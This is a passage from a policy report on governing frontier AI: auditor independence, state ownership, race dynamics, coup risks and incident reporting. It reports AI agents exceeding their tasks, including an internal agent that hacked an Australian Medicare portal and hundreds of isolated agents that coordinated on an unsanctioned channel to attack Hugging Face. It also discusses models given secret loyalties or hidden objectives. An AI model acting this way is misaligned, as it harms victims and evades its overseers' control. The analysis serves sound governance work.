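Developers could also set up the regulator themselves. An industry funds and runs a self-regulatory organisation, which can write rules for its members and punish those who break them. In the United States, FINRA regulates stockbrokers this way. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join, FINRA can fine or expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission has to approve most of its rules.

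An organisation like this could pay industry salaries and change its tests within weeks. If Congress created it, its members could also agree on common standards with less fear of antitrust suits. The companies that signed the White House accord already plan to set standards together, but they have no regulator to approve those standards.

The best precedent for self-regulation in a dangerous industry is probably nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose teams inspect each plant and compare it with the best in the industry. Joseph Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, argues that the institute worked because every utility knew that an accident at one plant would threaten all of them. The institute also had the backing of a government regulator that could shut a plant down.

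AI developers are in a similar position, since a catastrophe at one company would probably bring harsh rules for all. But the utilities mostly served separate regions and gained little from a neighbour's delay. An AI developer might vote for a strict test to slow down a rival, or against it to protect its own next release. FINRA also has thousands of members, so it can expel one without losing much. An organisation of five AI developers that expelled the biggest would lose much of its budget and all its influence over that developer's models.

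### What happened when auditors stopped working for the plants

A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have a private firm measure their pollution every year and report the results to the state regulator. The plants normally hire and pay these auditors.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group continued to hire its own auditors. For the other, the researchers made four changes over two years:

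- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements without warning.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, the auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, when 59 percent actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, so the auditors seem to have known what result their clients needed.

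Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Firms that audited plants in both groups also reported more truthfully on the plants that hadn't hired them. In response, plants under the new system cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group. Most of the drop came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish.

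The trial tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Central payment might have done much less if nobody had repeated the measurements. But the result is strong evidence that the same auditors can produce very different reports when their incentives change, and that honest reports can change what companies do if a regulator acts on them.

### What Boeing's employees did not pass on

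Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when a company's own employees check its work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to examine every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to certify parts on its behalf. Boeing still pays these employees and decides their promotions.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings from that sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS, and two planes crashed, killing 346 people.

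After an 18-month investigation, the House transportation committee found that Boeing had played down its MCAS software to the FAA (*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020). Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and some of the officials responsible for pilot training didn't know this when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual. In one simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation, and he considered the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about this result, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

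They may have had reason to keep quiet. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists.

A special committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was an effective part of a system with an excellent safety record. The FAA could hardly have certified modern airliners without it. Congress seems to have agreed, because its December 2020 reforms kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individuals chosen for the work and banned companies from interfering with them.

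A licensed verification organisation would be more independent than Boeing's employees were, since its staff would not work for the developer they check. The internal checking teams in the White House accord are closer to the Boeing case. But an outside checker can also be misled about what has changed. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's framework would describe how it decides whether it has substantially modified a model, using criteria from Commerce. If a developer gave an existing model the ability to run code on its own and called this a minor update, the verification organisation might not look closely until the next six-month report.

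The FAA also had decades of accident investigations, detailed technical standards and engineers who could recognise a dangerous design once they knew about it. Commerce would have to license people to judge AI models while it was still learning how to judge them itself. Private verification would need fewer government experts than ARI's plan, but the government would still need enough to tell a good verifier from a bad one.

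### Five clients and no smokestack

In Gujarat, a technician could check an auditor's reading by measuring the smoke from the same chimney. Nobody can check a measurement of catastrophic risk this way, because assessors disagree about how to measure it. A government laboratory could still rerun a verifier's tests, and the FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary order a second assessment to check the first one's findings. These checks would expose an assessor who invented results or skipped tests, but not an honest one whose test misses the danger.

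For the same reason, it would be hard to pay verifiers for accuracy or to judge them by outcomes. Suppose two verifiers have two clients each. The careful one keeps each client's risk of catastrophe at 1 percent a year, and the careless one allows 3 percent. After five years, the careful verifier has a 90 percent chance of a clean record and the careless one a 74 percent chance. Most likely neither has had a catastrophe, and the government can't use their records to tell which is more careful. Counting near misses would help, but a careful verifier may report more of them because it searches more thoroughly.

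The threat of revoking a licence is also weaker in a small market. There are only about five frontier companies, so perhaps two or three verification organisations could survive. If Commerce closed one, its clients would have to crowd into the others or go without. Accounting has had this problem since Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 and left most big companies with a choice of four auditors. A small market makes verifiers timid too, because one with two clients would lose half its income if it angered either.

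The bill would also protect licensed organisations from nearly all lawsuits after a catastrophe. A victim could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The argument for this is decent, since no insurer would cover a small firm against damage in the trillions, and without some protection perhaps nobody would apply for a licence. But the protection leaves losing the licence as the main penalty for careless work.

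Strict rules on independence could make the shortage of verifiers worse. Many of the people who can assess a frontier model have worked for a developer, and some still own its shares. Requiring them to sell the shares is reasonable, but excluding everyone who has worked at a frontier company in the past five years might leave an organisation without the expertise to do the job.

The easiest lesson to apply from Gujarat concerns who chooses and pays the auditor. Commerce could charge each very large developer a fee, pay the verifiers from a common fund and assign them to developers. With five developers and three verifiers, it could rotate the verifiers every two or three years. Each change would take some time and give more people access to sensitive systems, but no verifier would lose income by reporting that a developer had failed. The FRONTIER Act already charges large developers a fee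 to cover the cost of registration, but the July text has each developer hire its own verifier and leaves Commerce to manage the conflict of interest through rules it has yet to write.

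## Should the state own or direct frontier development?

Audits and release approval leave frontier models in private hands, even when an official can stop a release. Some people think this is a mistake for a technology this powerful, and want the state to give developers orders, buy stakes in them or build the models itself.

| Arrangement | Who owns the models | Who decides on training and release | What happens to commercial products |
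|---|---|---|---|
| Government as a large customer | The company | The company, within the terms of its contract | They continue |
| Compulsory direction under emergency law | The company | The company, except where an order overrides it | They continue, but government orders come first |
| Part-ownership | The company, which the state partly owns | The board, where the state may have seats | They continue, and the public shares the profits |
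| Public-private consortium | The companies, the state or both, depending on the contract | Officials and companies together | Companies sell civilian versions, probably later |
| National project | The state | Officials | Officials choose what to license |
| Multinational laboratory | Member governments together | A board on which members vote | The treaty decides |

### Orders without ownership

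A government that buys a lot of AI can write safety conditions into its contracts. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) recommends contracts that give both sides real bargaining power, including a veto over especially dangerous projects. But such conditions bind only companies that want the business. Anthropic, for example, risked its Pentagon agreement rather than drop its last two limits on how its AI could be used.

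The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War, lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them first if national defence requires it. The Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic in February but didn't. An order might reserve some of a developer's computing power for military work or safety tests. It is less clear whether an order could make a company remove safeguards, because federal rules let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply. The act is also poorly suited to slowing development, since Congress wrote it to increase production.

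A president would probably need a new law to take over a whole company. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, even during a war. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, and Anthropic alone was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of November.

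### The state as shareholder

The government could instead acquire shares. By the start of December 2026 it had stakes in 41 companies, including 10 percent of Intel, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. A Cato analyst said the administration had acquired the stakes without approval from Congress. President Trump had reportedly also considered a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia.

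In July, OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government 5 percent of its shares, probably through a public investment fund, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake*. No deal appears to have followed. A stake that small would give the public some of the profits but would not let the government outvote the other owners.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own enough shares in the largest AI companies to control their decisions. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, published in June, would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on these companies, payable in stock. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he explains that the government would use its votes and an equal number of board seats to block harmful decisions. CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* reports that a seven-member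 board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee the fund, and describes the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

Public ownership could in theory correct the incentive that makes companies rush. In the earlier two-company example, a public owner that counted all of the harm, not just the company's share, would put the expected harm from shipping early at 10, more than the 6 it could gain, so it would hold off.

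But a government that owns shares also loses money if its caution lowers the company's value. Half of Anthropic would be worth about $650 billion. If delaying a model cut the company's value by 5 percent, the public fund would lose $32.5 billion, and citizens who expected a dividend might complain. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted in CNA's *Explainer-Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms*, warns that the government would focus more on making its investment pay off than on protecting the public.

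The US Atomic Energy Commission had a conflict of interest because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. A government that owned AI companies would similarly need a regulator that didn't answer to the people managing its shares.

### From a prediction to a campaign

*IV. The Project*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), predicts some form of US government project by 2027 or 2028 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected officials to decide that AI was a decisive military technology after seeing shocking progress, and perhaps a demonstration that it could help novices make biological weapons or hack critical systems. Congress would then spend trillions of dollars, and a few hundred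 researchers would move to a secure site.

Aschenbrenner expected something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, and didn't think literal nationalisation was necessary. AI developers, cloud companies and the government would form a joint venture, and the developers would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). The state would keep the military uses, and companies would sell civilian products once the most dangerous period had passed, as Boeing did when it used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner.

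Some of this has happened. AI agents have broken into real organisations, and officials have treated frontier models as a security problem. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that a commission advising Congress on China formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. But the government had announced no such project by early December 2026. Emil Michael, who now helps lead the president's Super Intelligence Force, said in September that he hoped the government would not take ownership of AI companies, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*.

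The idea has also gained supporters on the left. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that oligarchs should not control a weapon of mass destruction. He added in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that he would never support a bailout of the companies' owners. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, suspects that the developers want a bailout. He claims that OpenAI and Anthropic talk about government intervention to shift their legal liabilities and secure their finances, according to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026).

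In Italy, the Five Star Movement has called for state-run AI to protect public institutions from the power of big technology companies. Il Foglio objects that this mixes up two aims, because a country could keep control of its data and check its AI systems while private companies ran them.

### Would one project end the race?

The case for merging the developers depends on the claims that a single project would stop them racing each other, protect its models better and be able to pause. The research organisation Forethought examines these claims in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which it calls a rough research note.

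A merger would reduce racing between American companies, although teams inside the project might still compete. But it would also end some useful competition, which gives companies a reason to look for faults in each other's models.

The bigger problem is that a race between companies could become a race between countries. China might respond to an American project by merging its own developers, and the two projects might be far more hostile to each other than the companies were. The race model by Armstrong and colleagues shows how these effects compete. In the version where every team knows everyone's capability, and with the importance of capability set at 2 as before, the probabilities of disaster are:

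| | Enmity of 0.4 | Enmity of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers | 39% | 67% |
| Two national projects | 19% | 42% |

If the teams' enmity stays at 0.4, merging five developers into two projects halves the risk. If it rises to 1, meaning each side thinks the other's victory is as bad as a disaster, the merged race is slightly more dangerous than the original one. The merger stops reducing risk at an enmity of about 0.9. So it still helps if relations get somewhat worse, but not if each government comes to believe that losing would be the end of its country.

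### Would it have time to pause?

Suppose the leading American company is two months ahead of its closest American rival and nine months ahead of China. It can stop for two months before anyone catches up. A project that merged the American companies could stop for nine, and pooling their computers might add another three. If China also merged its developers and gained six months, the American project would still lead by six months, three times as long as the company's lead on its own.

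Forethought doubts that the pooled computers would add much, because a large public project might be slow and bureaucratic, and China might try to hold it back, for example by blockading Taiwan. Forethought also points out that having time to pause doesn't guarantee anyone will use it. A president who had persuaded Congress to spend trillions on beating China might find it very hard to announce a six-month pause while the project was ahead.

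The example also shows that a merger may be unnecessary. If a law made all American developers stop at the same time, they would have the full nine months before China caught up. The law would have to cover internal use as well as release, and officials would have to be able to detect cheating. Passing and enforcing such a law would be difficult, but probably easier than merging five companies.

Aschenbrenner argues that regulation would be too slow once AI is improving itself, because the facts might change every week. He imagines officials learning in the same week that their safety test results look ambiguous and that China has stolen the model's weights. They would then have to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. He thinks such decisions need a chain of command like the one used in a war.

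He admits he isn't confident a government project would be competent. Even the Manhattan Project started badly: Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and the American committee for months ignored a British report that concluded a bomb was inevitable. Washington's treatment of its own AI testing office in 2026 isn't encouraging either. When several companies compete, a badly run one falls behind, but a single badly run project might have no competitor to replace it.

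### Would the models be safer from theft?

Security is the strongest reason for a state project, because stealing a model's weights gets around most other safeguards. *America's Superintelligence Project* claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer. That claim is hard to check, since a successful spy leaves little public evidence.

Aschenbrenner thinks a private company probably can't resist the full effort of a major intelligence service. Doing so would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring of researchers, guarded data centres and work in rooms built for classified material. Even that might not be enough, since Soviet spies stole the design of the plutonium bomb from the Manhattan Project despite its strict military security.

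A single project gives thieves fewer places to attack but a more valuable target. Suppose each of five companies has a 10 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 41 percent. Even if a merged project attracted so many more attackers that its risk was 30 percent, the overall chance of theft would fall. But if the government instead helped the five companies cut their risks to 4 percent each, the overall chance would be about 18 percent.

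Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several companies, though it admits its authors aren't security experts. It also thinks a merger would do more to stop terrorists and small states than to stop China, which has the skills to attack a well-defended project and would want the merged project's secrets even more.

### Is a merger inevitable?

Aschenbrenner mainly argues that a government project will happen whether or not people want one, so it would be better to start early and design it well. Forethought agrees that an early start would be better if a merger were certain, but rejects the main arguments that a merger is certain.

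One argument for state control is that training will become too expensive for more than one developer. But if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both profit. Another argument is that the first company to automate its research will leave everyone else behind. The government could prevent this by making the leader sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best, or sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computation. National security may also force the government to get involved, but it can do that through contracts with several companies.

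Forethought guesses that a merger would probably do more harm than good, though it considers the question very uncertain. Its main reason is that a single project would give too much power to too few people.

### How a few people could seize a country

Dictators have always needed soldiers to obey, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, so a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove this protection in three ways.

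The most obvious risk is that AI systems openly loyal to one person could help that person stage a coup. If robots replaced soldiers, a president could have them built to put the president's commands above the law. AI systems could also replace the officials and workers who might otherwise resist by going on strike. Even the people who helped with the coup would no longer be needed after it.

The head of an AI project could also order the systems that do its research to put a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to later ones. The armed forces might eventually buy some of these models, test them carefully and find nothing wrong. Researchers have already built experimental models that hide their goals until they have a chance to act.

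Finally, a small group could keep the best AI for itself and use it to plan a coup, hack into military systems or design weapons. A short lead might be enough. Davidson gives a 40 percent chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone will produce three years' worth of progress at recent rates. If that happened, a group with a four-month lead would have models three years ahead of everyone else's.

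All of this requires AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as strategy and hacking, and a coup using robot soldiers would also require armies to deploy them. But a group wouldn't necessarily need to control most of the army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

Davidson and colleagues illustrate the danger with a fictional scenario. In 2030 the US government merges frontier development into Project Prometheus, led by a Dr Reeves, who gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse his technology, so he has every new system built to be secretly loyal to him. Nobody outside the project has the skill to detect this. The armed forces deploy the systems, and when the president escalates a foreign conflict, Reeves uses combat robots to surround the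 White House.

A single project makes each step easier. Several companies could examine one another's models, and an army that bought from all of them wouldn't depend entirely on one developer. Prometheus has no competitors to examine its models or supply the army instead, and it is part of the government that is supposed to supervise it.

### Safeguards against a coup

Davidson and colleagues propose legal limits on what governments and developers may do with AI. Government AI systems could not serve a political party, and no single person could direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Developers would train their models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty into an AI system. They would also keep records of how staff use the models, because each conversation in a plot might look like ordinary work.

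These rules would have to bind the people at the top. Reeves succeeds partly because he can replace his staff and change the models by himself. If different teams wrote a model's instructions, prepared its data and trained it, he would need many more accomplices. The project could also record a digital fingerprint of the finished weights and keep copies in several places, so that anyone could check whether he had later changed the weights.

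Outside auditors would need to see the training data and code, because questioning the finished model may not be enough. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. The teams with access to the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed.

The most important safeguard is for several independent groups to have access to powerful AI, though developers wouldn't publish everything. They would share most planning abilities widely, give hacking abilities first to people who defend critical systems, and let several government bodies oversee military work. Auditors and employees would keep access to the models that do AI research, so that no executive could secretly build the next generation. The armed forces would buy from more than one supplier.

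Legislators from every major party would also receive information about what the models can do and who is using them. The Manhattan Project is a bad example because it was hidden from most of Congress and even the vice president. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials of any AI project.

These safeguards conflict with the security case for a merger. Protecting the weights requires limiting who can access them, but a small group with exclusive access could use the model to attempt a coup. Letting auditors inspect the model on guarded premises, without copying it, would partly address both risks. But officials could still cite the threat of spies to avoid inspection.

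A leader who was trying to seize power could also remove the safeguards. Davidson and colleagues accept this, but reply that no leader could remove all of them alone, and that people may not attempt a coup if they never see an easy chance. This reply is reasonable if the safeguards exist before the AI becomes powerful enough to help with a coup, but it is less reassuring for a project that a government sets up in a hurry during a crisis.

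Another approach, which Forethought suggests, is to limit the project to pretraining and safety tests. It could then share models slightly weaker than its best with private companies, which would adapt them and sell them to the public. The project would still have the strongest models, but it wouldn't control everyone's access to AI. Forethought admits that it hasn't seen a design that would reliably restrain a project once it had enormous power.

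### The same power in a company

Leaving development to companies doesn't remove the danger. Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to create secret loyalties. A private chief executive could do everything Reeves does before the robots reach the White House. Aschenbrenner thinks an AI company's chief executive could plausibly overthrow the US government.

He regards private control as the more radical choice. Democracies put elected governments in charge of armies and limit what those governments can do through courts, legislatures and the duty to refuse illegal orders. Nobody tries to prevent the misuse of nuclear weapons by giving several private companies their own arsenals. The special governance structures of AI companies have a poor record by comparison. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he returned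 to the job within days.

This is a strong argument for public authority over powerful AI, but a weaker one for a single public project. The US government already has an army, a police force and the power to tax. If it also had the only frontier models, anyone resisting a coup would have neither soldiers nor frontier AI. If several companies had frontier models, an executive who tried to seize power would face the government and rivals with similar models. A president who tried would need the companies' help, and at least one might refuse.

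Having several companies develop frontier AI gives limited protection against a coup, because they could all depend on government contracts, or one could get far enough ahead that its rivals no longer mattered. Several companies under public supervision still seem safer than one company or one state project, because more people would have to cooperate in a coup. If security eventually required a merger, the government would need the auditors, suppliers and legislative access in place first.

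### A laboratory with several governments

Several governments could own a project together if one government can't be trusted with it alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores this idea but describes most of the work as unfinished. One note in the series, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty and tentatively calls such a project feasible and desirable.

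A state-owned AI laboratory could be modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN belongs to its member states, each of which has one vote on its council. It does no military work and makes its results public. An AI laboratory with the same voting rule would give small countries a real say, but the United States would be unlikely to accept the same vote as a country that contributed almost nothing. The laboratory would also have to depart from CERN's openness by withholding dangerous models.

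The United States and other countries founded Intelsat in 1964 as a commercial service to run communications satellites. Members' votes depended on their share of the investment, and the American member started with a majority. Rose Hadshar of Forethought discusses this model in an interview, along with voting rules that might make an American-led coalition workable. Under an Intelsat for AI, member governments would own the models through the organisation and could sell access to customers in every member country. The United States might join because it would keep the most votes, and its allies might join because they would get a share of the technology.

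How much protection this gave would depend on the voting rules. If the United States had 55 percent of the votes and the board decided everything by simple majority, the other members could object to a training run but not stop it. If training a more powerful model required 70 percent of the votes, the United States would need partners with another 15 percent. Those partners could then block a reckless decision, though they could also delay an urgent one.

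Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI improves fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. The countries that wrote the project's voting rules would then have written something close to a world constitution. A coalition would give more people a say in those rules than one country or company would, but most of the world might still have no vote.

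A treaty also works only as long as its strongest member respects it. Aschenbrenner suggests a coalition of democracies modelled on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States agreed to pool their work on the atomic bomb and not to use the bomb against others without each other's consent. The agreement was secret, and three years later Congress passed a law that largely ended American nuclear cooperation with Britain. Partners in an AI laboratory would be better protected if they had their own data centres, staff and copies of the models, though each extra copy would give spies another target.

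## What can go wrong while responsibility is changing hands?

Congress could pass a new AI law in a day, but assembling the staff, tests and auditors it needs would take years. Meanwhile, developers would keep training models, old rules may end before new ones work, and warnings may reach officials late. If a model causes harm, everyone who checked it can blame someone else. The next government may also undo the arrangement.

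### Switching off state law too soon

A federal statute can pre-empt state laws immediately, but the federal rules that replace them need definitions, test methods and people who can apply them, and most of these don't exist yet. Khan sees this mismatch in OpenAI's June blueprint, which asks Congress to copy the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then displace them. She worries that Congress will enact pre-emption long before the rest is ready. California's law would then stop applying at once, with no working federal replacement.

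Congress could set deadlines for the slow parts, but agencies can miss them. A 2022 law told CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to write rules on which cyber incidents the operators of critical infrastructure must report. The final rules were due in October 2025, but Khan noted in June 2026 that there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. Defining one for loss of control over an AI system may be harder, because it is much less well understood than cyberattacks.

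Suppose Congress overrode the state laws on 1 March 2027, the federal definitions took 18 months to write, and licensing the first assessors took another 12 months. Until September 2028, a developer could abandon the safety framework it wrote for California without breaking any law. Illinois's mandatory audits, due from January 2028, would never begin, and no federal assessor would be available before September 2029.

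Vague wording could widen the gap. OpenAI's blueprint would displace state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". Khan expects that phrase to cause years of litigation unless Congress defines it precisely. For example, if a developer's agent emptied customers' bank accounts and a state fined the developer, the developer could argue that this was a loss of control, which only the federal government may regulate.

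A safer order would be:

1. Congress enacts the duties that already have templates, such as published frameworks and protection for whistleblowers. State laws stay in force, and a single filing satisfies both levels of government.
2. It funds the federal testing office, which hires staff and obtains their security clearances.
3. The office publishes definitions and test methods after public comment, and tries them out on a few models.
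4. Assessors, whether officials or licensed private bodies, complete a first assessment of every developer they are supposed to check.
5. Only then does federal law displace the matching state duty. If a court strikes down the federal duty or Congress stops paying for it, the state duty revives.

Developers would have to obey two systems for a while, but the extra cost should be modest because the three state laws are so similar. A bigger problem is that somebody has to declare the fourth step complete, and a White House that wanted the state laws gone could approve an office that lacked the staff and computers to do its job. Congress could prevent this by tying pre-emption to facts that a court can check, such as the number of assessments completed.

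The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, gets the order wrong because it would pre-empt state laws before federal oversight is working. Representative Trahan's plan to displace only weaker state laws would remove most of the danger if "weaker" is judged by how the rules work in practice. A federal audit duty may look stricter on paper than Illinois's, but it is weaker while there are no licensed auditors.

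### An email to a public inbox

Officials can't act on an incident they haven't heard about. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the aftermath from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister gave to parliament in November.

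OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models. After failing to get private data from another health agency, it hacked into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
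| OpenAI has not noticed the break-in | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI knows but has not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| OpenAI has emailed a government agency, but the prime minister's office doesn't know | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |
| The prime minister's office knows but the public doesn't | 19 to 23 September | About 4 days |

The longest delay came before OpenAI knew about the break-in, which it found only by reviewing the records of billions of agent runs. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, but OpenAI took at least four more weeks to tell anyone in Australia. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI admitted that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

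The government lost time too, because nobody at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw OpenAI's email for almost 36 hours. OpenAI had sent it to an address where the agency collects security tips from the public. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke has said attackers now exploit a newly found flaw within about 10 hours, compared with two and a half years in the past. At that speed, another attacker who had found the same flaw could have used it before anyone read the warning.

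Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated its impact as low and took the portal offline. Its security team concentrated on the technical fix. It hadn't contacted Australia's AI Safety Institute when the minister's office asked about it on 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident in New York four days later, according to SBS News's *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had taken "way too long".

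Officials also wanted to control when the story came out. On 18 September the agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. An agency has a good reason to keep a flaw quiet until it has fixed it, but the portal had already been offline for three days, and such an agreement can also spare a minister embarrassment.

The attack on Hugging Face came to light much faster, mainly because the victim noticed it. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), and told the public later that month. In the Medicare case, the victim noticed nothing, so discovery depended on OpenAI's search.

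### Would OpenAI have had to report?

Reporting deadlines generally start when a developer learns of an incident, which may be long after it happens. The table applies the main American and European deadlines to both events, counting from the days when OpenAI is known to have been aware of its agents' involvement. This assumes for now that both events would have been reportable.

| Deadline | Medicare report due | Hugging Face report due |
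|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act) | 15 August | 23 July |
| 5 days (EU code, for a serious cybersecurity breach) | 17 August | 25 July |
| 15 days (California) | 27 August | 4 August |
| What OpenAI did | Emailed Services Australia on 10 September | Told the public in late July |

OpenAI missed even the latest of these deadlines by two weeks in the Medicare case. In the Hugging Face case, it would easily have met California's deadline and might have met the others.

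But OpenAI probably didn't have to report the Medicare break-in to any American state. The New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect. California's law had, but in most cases it requires a report only if somebody is hurt. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The Medicare agent got around the portal's protections, but nothing published suggests that it deceived OpenAI.

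The Hugging Face attack is a more borderline case. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. A prosecutor could call that deception. OpenAI could reply that the agents had only used a channel nobody had closed, or that the attack had begun in a test. The second reply seems weak because California's law excludes deception during a test only if the test was designed to provoke it, and this one measured hacking skill.

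European law is also unclear. An attack on an outside company looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, but both events involved internal agents. The Commission also could not enforce the rules until 2 August. The FRONTIER Act would be clearer because it would make any loss of control reportable, even if no one was injured.

None of these deadlines would have shortened the first 54 days. Starting the deadline when a company learns of an incident gives it a reason not to look too hard, but starting it when the incident happens would punish a company for not reporting something it could not have known about. A law could solve this by also requiring developers to review what their agents do. If a law had required OpenAI to check the records of any internal agent with internet access within seven days and report within another three, Australia could have known by 29 June, 73 days earlier than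 it did.

### What a reporting rule needs

Khan lists four things a reporting duty needs: a definition of an incident, a deadline, a named recipient and rules on confidentiality. The definition is the hardest to get right. If agents stray outside their instructions in 1 of every 100,000 runs and a developer carries out two billion runs, a duty to report every case would produce 20,000 reports, and officials would probably miss the important ones. But a duty limited to deaths and injuries would have produced no report about Medicare.

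A workable rule could require the developer to send a short notice within 72 hours whenever an agent enters an outsider's system without permission, and a fuller account later. The developer could summarise smaller failures every month. The first notice should go to the victim as well as the regulator, since only the victim can close the security hole. It should also go to an office staffed around the clock. Khan points out that no such rule covers models whose weights are public, because the developer can't see what other people's copies do.

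AI companies' own incident reporting has improved, but they still control its timing. News reports in September said that OpenAI would publish incidents within six business days once they were "ready for disclosure", and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation, but OpenAI decides when an incident is ready. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Australian legislators that the company had added monitoring and would support a mandatory reporting framework, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

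Australia now plans to replace this discretion with law. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations from a rapid review by government agencies, though it hasn't released the review. The third recommendation is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government went further in its announcement, promising a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" or for refusing independent checks, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A bill is due in 2027.

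Companies that report incidents on time should get some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics. This could encourage honesty, but the protection should cover only the failure to prevent the incident, not a failure to fix it. The US president's task force has warned developers about "delayed notification" without setting a deadline, Stan reported, so a developer can't tell when a report becomes late.

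### Who pays when an approved model causes harm?

Suppose a licensed auditor passes a model and an agency then approves it. A criminal uses the model to shut down hospital computers across a country, causing $100 billion in damage that the criminal can't pay for. The developer could truthfully say that the agency approved the model, the agency that it relied on the developer's data, and the auditor that its contract covered only whether the developer had followed its own framework.

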